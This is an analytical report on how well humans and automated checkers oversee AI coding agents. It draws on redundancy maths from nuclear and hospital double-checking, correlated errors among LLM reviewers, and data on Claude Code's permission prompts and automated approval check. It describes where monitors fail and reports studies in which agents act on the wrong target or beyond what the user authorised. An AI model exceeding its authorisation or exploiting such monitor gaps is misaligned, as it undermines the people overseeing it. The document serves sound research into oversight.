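In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), 80 people judged whether images contained more orange or more blue, with help from an automated assistant. The assistant's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps or fell from 100% to 50%. Participants learned the right answer after every image, yet their stated trust did not follow the changes. Those who started with the reliable assistant trusted it more throughout, even after it had become no better than chance.

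Behaviour may adjust a little even when stated trust doesn't. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants answered first, saw the assistant's recommendation and could then change their answer, all without feedback. Stated trust again stayed flat. But when the assistant disagreed with them, participants gradually became less willing to switch to its answer if its reliability was falling, and more willing if it was rising. Switching fell by an estimated 3 percentage points or so with each step down in reliability, or about 15 points over a total drop of 50. Neither trend was significant by itself, although the difference between them was.

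*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect automated aid is, perhaps because they expected it to be flawless. But it also notes that people often keep relying on flawed automation to save effort for other tasks, and that an aid less than about 70 to 75% reliable may leave them worse off than no aid.

Even a complete breakdown may not restore full attention. In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 flight experiment, the program caught no malfunctions. Participants used to steady reliability improved, but still caught fewer malfunctions than those used to changing reliability.

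A developer supervising an agent usually gets less feedback than the students classifying ships. If the developer finds out whether a command was right only one time in ten, seeing 23 outcomes takes 230 commands. The physicians and students listening to heart sounds had no correct diagnoses to check theirs against. When the AI went from nine right answers in ten to none, their average trust in it fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

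## What a second checker adds

If one checker catches 70% of faults, a second who is equally good should catch 70% of those the first missed. Together they would catch 91%, and a third checker would bring the total to 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives this example in discussing why two radiologists often read the same mammogram. But the arithmetic requires the checkers to miss errors independently, and Cymek notes that people who repeat each other's work rarely do. In general,

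catch rate of the pair = 1 − P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Dependence is the tendency of two checkers to miss the same errors. If the checkers are independent, the second has a 30% chance of missing an error that the first missed. If the second misses everything the first missed, that chance is 100%, and the pair catches no more than the first checker would alone.

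### Formulas from the nuclear industry

Many engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents quantify dependence with a method called THERP, which Swain and Guttmann set out in 1983 in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that a second task fails when the first has failed. In the table, N is the second checker's ordinary miss rate, and both checkers are equally good.

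| Dependence | P(second misses, given that the first missed) | Pair's catch rate if each catches 70% | Pair's catch rate if each catches 66.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 91.0% | 88.6% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 80.5% | 77.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 70.0% | 66.3% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five formulas have the same form:

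P(second misses, given that the first missed) = w + (1 − w) × N

The weight w is 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for these weights, although engineers have used them unchanged for four decades. A 1980 draft of the handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls them interim values and says Swain and Guttmann dropped an earlier set because low dependence came out too far from zero. The levels are therefore better understood as labels for the strength of dependence than as measurements.

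Approval by two checkers is also weaker evidence that an item is sound when they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each checker catches 70% of faulty items and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, and either can reject an item. One checker is 3.2 times as likely to approve a sound item as a faulty one. For approval by both, the ratio is 10 if they miss faults independently, but only 4.6 if their misses are highly dependent. In both cases, the pair rejects nearly 10% of sound items, assuming their false rejections are independent.

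### Nurses checking alone and in pairs

A randomised trial from March 2026 can be compared directly with these predictions. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs, with each nurse checking separately. The researchers hid errors among the doses, giving the nurses 640 chances to catch one. Nurses caught 66.3% of errors alone and 77.7% in pairs.

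If the nurses had missed errors independently, pairs would have caught 88.6%. High dependence predicts 77.5%, almost exactly the observed rate. Solving the formula gives w = 49%, though the close match with THERP's 50% is partly luck. If the rate for single nurses is treated as exact, the margin of error for pairs is consistent with any weight from about 30% to 70%. The trial's statistically adjusted estimate of the relative improvement was also smaller, at 11% rather than the 17% calculated from the two rates.

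The gain appeared only among nurses with at least five years of experience, who caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with a double check. That corresponds to a dependence weight of 17%, close to moderate. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a double check, a drop that could be due to chance.

If that drop is real, dependence between the checkers cannot explain it, because even two people who miss exactly the same errors should do as well as one. For the pair to do worse, at least one of them must check less well than they would alone.

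The trial found signs of social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task because they are doing it in a team. This was particularly true of less experienced nurses, who detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A detection rate of 73% for nurses checking alone therefore implies about 58% for first checkers. If the pair together caught 67%, the second nurse found only about a fifth of the errors the first had missed.

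Loafing and shared blind spots can produce the same overall catch rate. If working in a pair lowered each nurse's catch rate from 66% to 53%, two nurses whose misses were fully independent would also catch 77.7% of errors together, so we can't tell from the 77.7% which cause was responsible. The cause matters because a nurse who is loafing could find more errors by trying harder, but effort alone may not help if neither nurse knows that a dose is wrong.

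### What the second checker can see

Cymek tested for loafing directly, by measuring how long people searched images for rare targets and how much of each image they covered. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. There was no sign of loafing when the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks, but when they could, they searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors.

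But the second inspectors did not find significantly fewer targets, and they raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, teams found more targets than people working alone. The groups were small enough that a modest drop in targets found could have gone undetected, but adding a second person still seems to have helped despite the shorter searches.

The first checker's reliability may affect how hard the second one tries. In an earlier study that Cymek describes, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) extended the question to machines in *Lean back or lean in?*, where people inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked. In a later paper, Cymek takes such research as a sign that people who work with technology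 may loaf too.

A good first checker who removes the errors they find also makes errors rarer for the second checker. Suppose 2% of items are faulty and the first checker rejects 70% of the faulty ones. Only about 0.6% of the items that reach the second checker are faulty, so the second checker may miss a larger share of them because of the low-prevalence effect, even without loafing.

### Double checks in ordinary hospital work

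In the trial, the researchers made sure that the nurses checked separately. Separate checking seems to be rare on hospital wards. In a study at a children's hospital in Sydney, researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses did one for only 36, or 1%. For 92.5%, they did what the researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse tells the other what to expect.

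Where a double check was mandatory, the researchers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a complete double check and 71 per 100 without one. If second nurses had corrected even a third of the errors, the double-checked doses might have had about 47 per 100. The comparison is imprecise because only 231 of these doses lacked a complete double check, and those may have differed from the rest. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the result was compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The study is therefore good evidence that independent checks were rare, but weaker evidence that the checks nurses did make were useless.

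When a double check was optional, nurses did one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and those doses had 29% lower odds of an error. A nurse who asks for help because something looks unusual may get a more careful check than one who asks because the rules require it. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful themselves, so the result doesn't prove that voluntary checks work better. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found just three good-quality studies, only one of which linked double checking with fewer errors.

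Many hospitals explain little about what makes a check independent. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined policies from 82 English hospital organisations. All required double checks for at least some medicines, 63% said that the checks should be independent, and 26% gave further detail on how to do this or why it matters. A nurse who names the drug when asking for a check tells the colleague what to find, but one medication safety officer told them that a nurse will often ask "can you check this morphine?" instead of "what is this?"

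Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped double checks or did them less rigorously because of interruptions, time pressure and a lack of available colleagues. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question what a senior colleague has prepared. Zhao and colleagues add that studies often count a documented second check as compliance without establishing how independent it was. By that measure, compliance in Sydney would have been over 90%.

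### Wrong vials and wrong doses

The gain from a second checker also depends on the type of error. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) reports a simulation in which double checks caught 100% of wrong vials and 33% of wrong doses. Both rates were higher than the 79% and 17% expected if the two checkers missed errors independently.

Chance may explain part of this, since only 2 of 22 pairs of nurses in the single-check group and 7 of 21 in the double-check group found the wrong dose. The instruction to double-check may also have led nurses to make a comparison they would otherwise have skipped, much as White's checklist item led nurses to check the patient's armband. In that case, the second checker would have added a step to the work rather than repeated the first check.

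Even so, two thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the wrong dose. When a single checker is very likely to miss an error, adding more checkers is an inefficient way to catch it. If ten nurses checked the dose independently, each with the single checkers' 9% chance of catching the error, all ten would still miss it 39% of the time.

### Why the same error fools both checkers

Two checkers who work separately and diligently can still miss the same error if they rely on the same faulty information. Suppose a pharmacy puts the wrong label on a syringe. Two nurses each compare the label with the prescription and correctly find that they match, but neither comparison can show that the label is wrong for the syringe.

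The NRC's draft handbook illustrates the problem with the example of a person checking their own tax return. If they repeat a sum by adding the column in the opposite direction, the draft assumes low but not zero dependence between the two attempts, because they may have written a 3 that looks like an 8 and may misread it again. Waiting a day should make the second attempt at the arithmetic practically independent of the first. Waiting will not help much if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, because the person will probably interpret it the same way the next day. The draft assumes high or complete dependence for such errors.

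A small share of misleading cases is enough to undo most of the promised gain. Suppose that any checker misses 90% of the errors in a quarter of cases, because something in the surroundings is misleading, and 10% in the rest. The average miss rate is still 30%. But two checkers who work entirely separately will both miss

0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 21%

of the errors, so they catch 79% instead of 91%. A third checker raises this only to 82%, because nearly all the remaining errors are misleading ones. More generally,

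P(both miss) = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across errors

The more errors differ in how hard they are to catch, the less a second checker adds. So an experiment can't properly measure dependence between checkers if all its planted errors are equally hard to catch.

Deleting the shared branches is an error of this kind, because a colleague double-checking the command would have only the same ambiguous request to compare it with.

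### An AI reviewer for an AI producer

Developers can now have a second AI model review an agent's work within minutes, which makes adding a second checker much easier. But the reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an external specification, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself, not against what the user intended. If the two models also come from the same family, with similar training, the paper predicts that the pair will miss nearly as many errors as either would alone.

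The same model can still find many of its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of code that the models had written themselves and that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. When asked to look for security vulnerabilities, the models identified 70 of the 89, or 79%. This rules out complete dependence between writing errors and checking errors, at least for this type of fault. But the researchers had told the models what to look for, and all the code was vulnerable, so the 79% doesn't measure how often the models would object to sound code.

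A reviewer that works out its own answer first will approve a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake:

catch rate = 1 − P(reviewer is wrong, given that the producer is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% on questions about Colombian law. A reviewer that is wrong on half of the questions the producer gets wrong would catch 70% of the producer's errors at the 60% rate and about 57% at the 87% rate.

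Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others against its own answers, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

### Whether a different model helps

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared two reviews by the same model with reviews by two different models. The models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors, all generated by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

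The mixed pair's misses were still partly dependent. The two reviews found 56 and 64 errors on their own, so together they would have caught about 64% of the errors if their misses were independent. The corresponding weight in the THERP formula is roughly 30%, between moderate and high dependence.

It is less clear whether the difference between the models helped. GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Results also varied between runs. The 56.7% was the highest result for any mixed pair, though even the lowest, 44.7%, exceeded the best result for two Claude reviews. The errors were also planted, and the producer might not make the same ones itself. A reviewer from the same model family might do worse on the producer's own mistakes, because whatever caused a mistake could also keep the reviewer from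 noticing it.

The most capable models may be even more dependent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, judge which of two AI responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. When two checkers have the same miss rate, this correlation equals the weight w in the THERP formula, so these models were slightly above high dependence. At that correlation, a judge that is wrong 8% of the time overall would be wrong on about 60% of the cases another judge got wrong.

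Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges all appear to fail when the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker models, but such errors could matter more for judges that make few mistakes. The estimate also rests on only 400 comparisons, of which each judge got about 30 wrong.

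Adding more models does little if they share their errors. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements.

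A majority vote can be worse than the best single model. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best one. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A rule that rejects work whenever any reviewer objects would use more of that knowledge than a vote, but it would also reject good work whenever any reviewer objected by mistake.

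Choosing models that differ more should help, but whether they come from different companies is a poor measure of how much they differ. Tieman and Markou's *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models by how differently they structured their text. Shared failures were about half as common in the most different pairs as in the most similar ones, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. A person and an automated permission check might differ more than two models do, though the gain from using both would still depend on how much the errors they catch overlap.

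Giving the reviewer information that the producer did not use may help more. The original request is probably not enough. In Song's experiment, reviewers who saw it did no better than those who saw only the finished work, and the producer had worked from the same request, with any ambiguities it contained. Running a test written by someone else, or asking the user which branches to delete, could reveal an error that both models would otherwise miss.

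## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. It can read files in its working folders without asking.

The prompt shows the action, such as the command that deletes the shared branches, but not everything the user needs to judge it. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, distinguish three things that a request can leave unclear: which operation the user wants, which object it should affect, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect something other people share. They match these to the attributes that a model from NIST, the US standards agency, requires for deciding whether to authorise a request. The user can see that the command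 deletes branches, and perhaps which ones, but not whether a colleague still needs one of them.

Anthropic has had to give its automated permission check more context. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the check now receives the current state of the code. Before an upload, it looks up whether the destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one. A person can look up these facts too, but that takes longer than clicking approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who are told by guidelines and interfaces to double-check the agent but aren't given the means to do it.

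Vague requests often lead to wrong actions. Ji and colleagues wrote 2,208 requests for 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches, and made nearly all of them unclear in some respect. They tested five combinations of agent and model. When the agents acted, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs affected the wrong target or went further than necessary. The agents were barely less likely to act when the request mentioned a shared or live system. They ran without permission prompts, so the study can't show how many of these actions a person would have stopped. But it suggests that permission prompts following a vague request are far more likely than most to involve a faulty action, even though they look the same.

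### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, published in August 2026, is the most direct measurement of how often people catch a dangerous action at a permission prompt. The paid testers reviewed 1,053 dangerous commands, none of which ever ran, and rejected 143 (13.6%). The automated permission check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that a tester had rejected. With this many testers, chance could shift the human catch rate by about two percentage points either way.

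Testers rejected about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The program's rejection rate did not change with session length. Habituation or tiredness could explain the testers' decline. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

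Because the commands were clearly dangerous, most testers who read them should have recognised the danger. The 13.6% therefore probably reflects how often people read a prompt and care about the result, more than it reflects how well they judge a difficult case. Deleting shared branches is a harder case because the command looks like a reasonable response to the request.

### What these approvals are worth

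The likelihood ratio of an approval also requires a false rejection rate, and the experiment's published results don't include one. In real use, people reject 3% of permission prompts, which can serve as a stand-in:

likelihood ratio of a tester's approval = (1 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.136) = 0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12

The stand-in is rough because it comes from different people and some of the rejected commands must have been faulty. But the result hardly depends on it. The ratio would be 1.16 with no false rejections and 1.08 with a false-rejection rate of 7%.

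Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' work. It therefore allowed 99.6% of them, which is about 9 times the 11% miss rate in the August experiment.

| Checker and faulty actions | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, all planted commands | 13.6% | 3% | 1.12 |
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 3% | 1.17 |
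| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 1.02 |
| Automated check, same planted commands | 89% | 0.4% | 9.0 |
| Automated check, 52 real cases | 83% | 0.4% | 5.9 |

If 2% of commands are faulty, the odds that a command is sound are 49 to 1 before anyone checks it. A tester's approval raises them to 55 to 1, but only to 50 to 1 after 50 prompts. Approval by the automated check raises them to about 440 to 1.

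The ratio of 9.0 is only an estimate, because it combines results from two versions of the program and two kinds of work. The false rejection rate again has little effect on the ratio, since even a rate of 5% would give 8.6. The choice of faulty actions has a larger effect, as the last row of the table shows.

Anthropic could have made the program's approvals more informative by accepting more false alarms. The program's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Alone, this stage misses 6.6% of the real cases and blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions, so it is about 14 times as likely to approve an ordinary action as a real case. A second stage then reasons through whatever the first one flagged, which cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raises the miss rate on the real cases to 17%. A false alarm does fairly little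 harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed without interrupting the user.

### How people use the prompts

Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. The rate may have risen because people became less attentive, because the agent improved, or because the mix of commands that trigger a prompt changed.

An automated check can approve actions at just as high a rate as people do. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has one called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it approves about 99% of the actions it reviews. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and Auto-review approved 713 of them. Fatigue can't explain a program's high approval rate, so people's high approval rate is weak evidence that they approve without reading,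 and the planted commands are much better evidence.

Many users also choose settings that reduce how often they are asked for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing certain shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow commands that start an interpreter, such as Python. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

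A narrow permission rule can improve review. If a user lets the agent run a code formatter without asking, fewer routine prompts distract them. But a rule that allows an interpreter such as Python removes many of the most important prompts, because the interpreter can run almost any program, including one that deletes files. Such rules therefore don't apply while the automated check is handling approvals.

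Actions that never trigger a prompt lower the overall catch rate. Suppose people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompted, and these commands are equally common in sessions with and without checks. If a quarter of sessions have no checks, people catch about 10% of all dangerous commands. Broad rules that let commands run without a prompt in the remaining sessions reduce this further.

Experienced users more often let an agent act without approving each action themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5%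 for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that the second strategy catches as many errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and some wanted to take the next step themselves. An interruption may also come too late, because a command can delete a branch before anyone has read the command.

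Growing trust may not explain the whole increase in automatic approval. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's default settings required manual approval at the time, so some people may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start and only later learned how. People who disliked working with the agent are also less likely to have reached 750 sessions.

With the automated check now on by default, people see fewer prompts for single actions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the prompts people do see will more often follow something risky.

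### Why plans get more scrutiny

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, 13 times the rejection rate for permission prompts. Several differences between plans and permission prompts could contribute to this gap.

A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted than a permission prompt is. It describes the work before the agent starts, and it can state in plain words that the agent will delete old branches from the server. A user who meant to delete only the branches on their own machine can then spot the misunderstanding. The permission prompt for the same deletion shows a command that the user must first interpret.

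Plans also come less often than permission prompts, and at a more convenient moment. A developer may answer dozens of prompts in the middle of other work, but sees a plan when they have to decide what happens next. If users object to four plans in ten, they have good reason to expect a problem in the next one, whereas after a long run of harmless commands they come to expect none.

Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive. A user who merely prefers a different approach can ask for it before any work starts, whereas rejecting a command stops work already under way. People who ask the agent to plan first may also be more inclined to review its work, which could explain some of the gap. Anthropic could separate the effect of the format from these other differences by presenting the same proposed deletion to some users as a plan and to others as a command.

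A reviewer who rejects many plans isn't necessarily judging them independently. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. At decisions with more than one reasonable answer, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. If each decision had two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half of the time. Following the agent was not an error here, because the options were all reasonable. But the result suggests that an agent can largely determine what people choose even when they take part in the decision and feel that they made it.

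### How far to trust the comparison

The 13.6% figure may not carry over to everyday work. The testers had little reason to read the prompts carefully because none of their own code was at stake, and a developer whose own database is at risk might well catch more. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were more obvious than many real mistakes.

However, low stakes would have to explain a very large gap. Even if developers working on their own code caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would catch 41%, less than half the program's rate. Their approvals would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

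The experiment also measured how people typically approve actions, not how well careful reviewers do. In March, Anthropic wrote that the automated check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August results are consistent with this and suggest that few people review every action that carefully, at least in a test environment.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Fewer prompts let its agents work longer without supervision, and the company reports that business customers using the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. Anthropic designed the experiment, chose the commands and built the program that performed better, but it published the program's 17% miss rate on real cases. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that the program is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also noted that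 it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about protection against malicious instructions.

Anthropic's data from real sessions is weaker evidence. In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model graded the harm from 0 to 10, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

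These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk in an average session. Suppose the systems flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 automated ones. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 automated ones, making automated sessions the riskier kind. The order reverses in this way whenever the systems flag automated sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

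Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to do serious damage, so manual approval could look worse than it is. It also recommends the automated check for long tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to cause harm, so the bias could instead favor manual approval.

The grading adds further uncertainty because the model may have counted harm as unrequested when a user had not asked for an action but had read the prompt and knowingly approved it. Random grading errors would matter less, since they would affect both modes. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic examined, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't rule out differences between the sessions as the cause.

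### When the request is ambiguous

A program that approves actions for a user has to infer what the user would have allowed. Anthropic's program is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic found that in the real cases the program missed, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as covering the action. For instance, a user may ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without meaning that it can overwrite the project's history.

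An independent test suggests that this weakness can be severe. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the automated check on actions that followed 128 requests for tasks such as cleaning up branches. Each request made the user's goal clear but left the exact target, the reach of the action or the level of risk unclear. They compared 253 actions with what each request had authorised and found that the check let through 81% of the actions that exceeded it.

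One reason is that the program never judged 37% of the actions. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without this check, because users can review those edits later. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the program missed 70.3% of the faulty ones and blocked 31.9% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio of an approval was 0.681 / 0.703, or 0.97, which is so close to 1 that the difference could easily be chance. On these requests, the program's approval gave no evidence of whether an action stayed within its limits.

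The test shows how much an 89% catch rate depends on the planted commands being clearly dangerous. It does not refute Anthropic's figures, because Ji and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult and describe them as fundamentally different from ordinary use. Anthropic has also revised the program since April.

The program seems to have responded to how risky an action looked rather than to whether the user had authorised it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, reports that false rejections rose from 9.2% for low-risk requests to 34.8% for those involving high-impact shared environments. This fits Anthropic's own finding that the program is better at detecting dangerous actions than at detecting whether the user consented to them.

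When a request is ambiguous, the user has an advantage over any program because they know which branches they meant. It is unclear how often that knowledge leads people to reject a wrong action, because Anthropic's testers judged commands that were dangerous whatever the request, and Ji and colleagues tested only the program. A fair comparison would have developers give an agent vague instructions for their own projects, and would measure how often the developers and the program each stop the agent when it misunderstands.

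## Reviewing an agent's finished work

Someone reviewing finished work has more to read than someone answering a permission prompt, but usually has more time. The work can be thousands of lines long. The reviewer can run the program, try it on new examples or ask the agent to explain it. The work may have already passed its tests before the reviewer sees it.

Agents tend to write more code than a task needs. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' patches for a standard set of programming problems were consistently longer than the reference solutions. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. At 200 lines an hour, the pace that Kemerer and Paulk tested, reviewing one such week would take 50 to 100 hours.

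Passing tests could spare reviewers much of that reading, but only if the tests check for the fault. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent often writes the tests together with the code, so the tests are not independent evidence that the code is correct. Suppose an agent wrongly takes "clean up old branches" to mean the branches on the shared server. It could write a test confirming that those branches are gone, and the test would pass.

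### Programs that passed their checks

In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Each of the 36 participants built six small Python programs with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail. A program had to pass these checks before participants could hand it over, but participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

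| Program | Silent defect | Resolved | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Drops members from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 |
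| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 |

The billing program did not subtract refunds from what each member owed. Anyone who entered a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would have seen a balance of 50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the problem.

The defect in the room program was a single comparison that used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so the program merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00. Only one of 12 participants resolved it. Resolution rates for the six defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so the 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

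Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants also did much better in the second round, resolving 18 of 35 defects (51%) compared with 10 of 36 in the first (28%). Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three programs had performed, revealing the hidden faults, and one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers don't get this feedback in ordinary work, so the first-round rate is probably a better guide to everyday review, though practice may explain some of the improvement. At the first-round rate, participants would be at most 1.4 times as likely to approve a sound program as a defective one.

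### Why confident reviewers missed the defects

Most participants did check the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required automatic checks. The 43 misses break down as follows:

- In 6 cases, the participant relied on the automatic checks alone.
- In 23, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.
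- In 5, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise it.
- In 4, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

In 34 of the 43 misses (the first three groups), participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. When they did produce it, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. The main difficulty was therefore choosing what to test, much as many hospital staff never compared the wristband with the medical record. The second round fits this explanation. Participants were no more likely to make extra checks than in the first round, but the share whose checks exposed the defect rose from 42% to 57%.

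Participants' confidence ratings were little help in identifying missed defects, since 79% of the misses had a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. A team that re-examined only the programs with a confidence rating of 3 or lower would have found at most 9 of the 43 missed defects.

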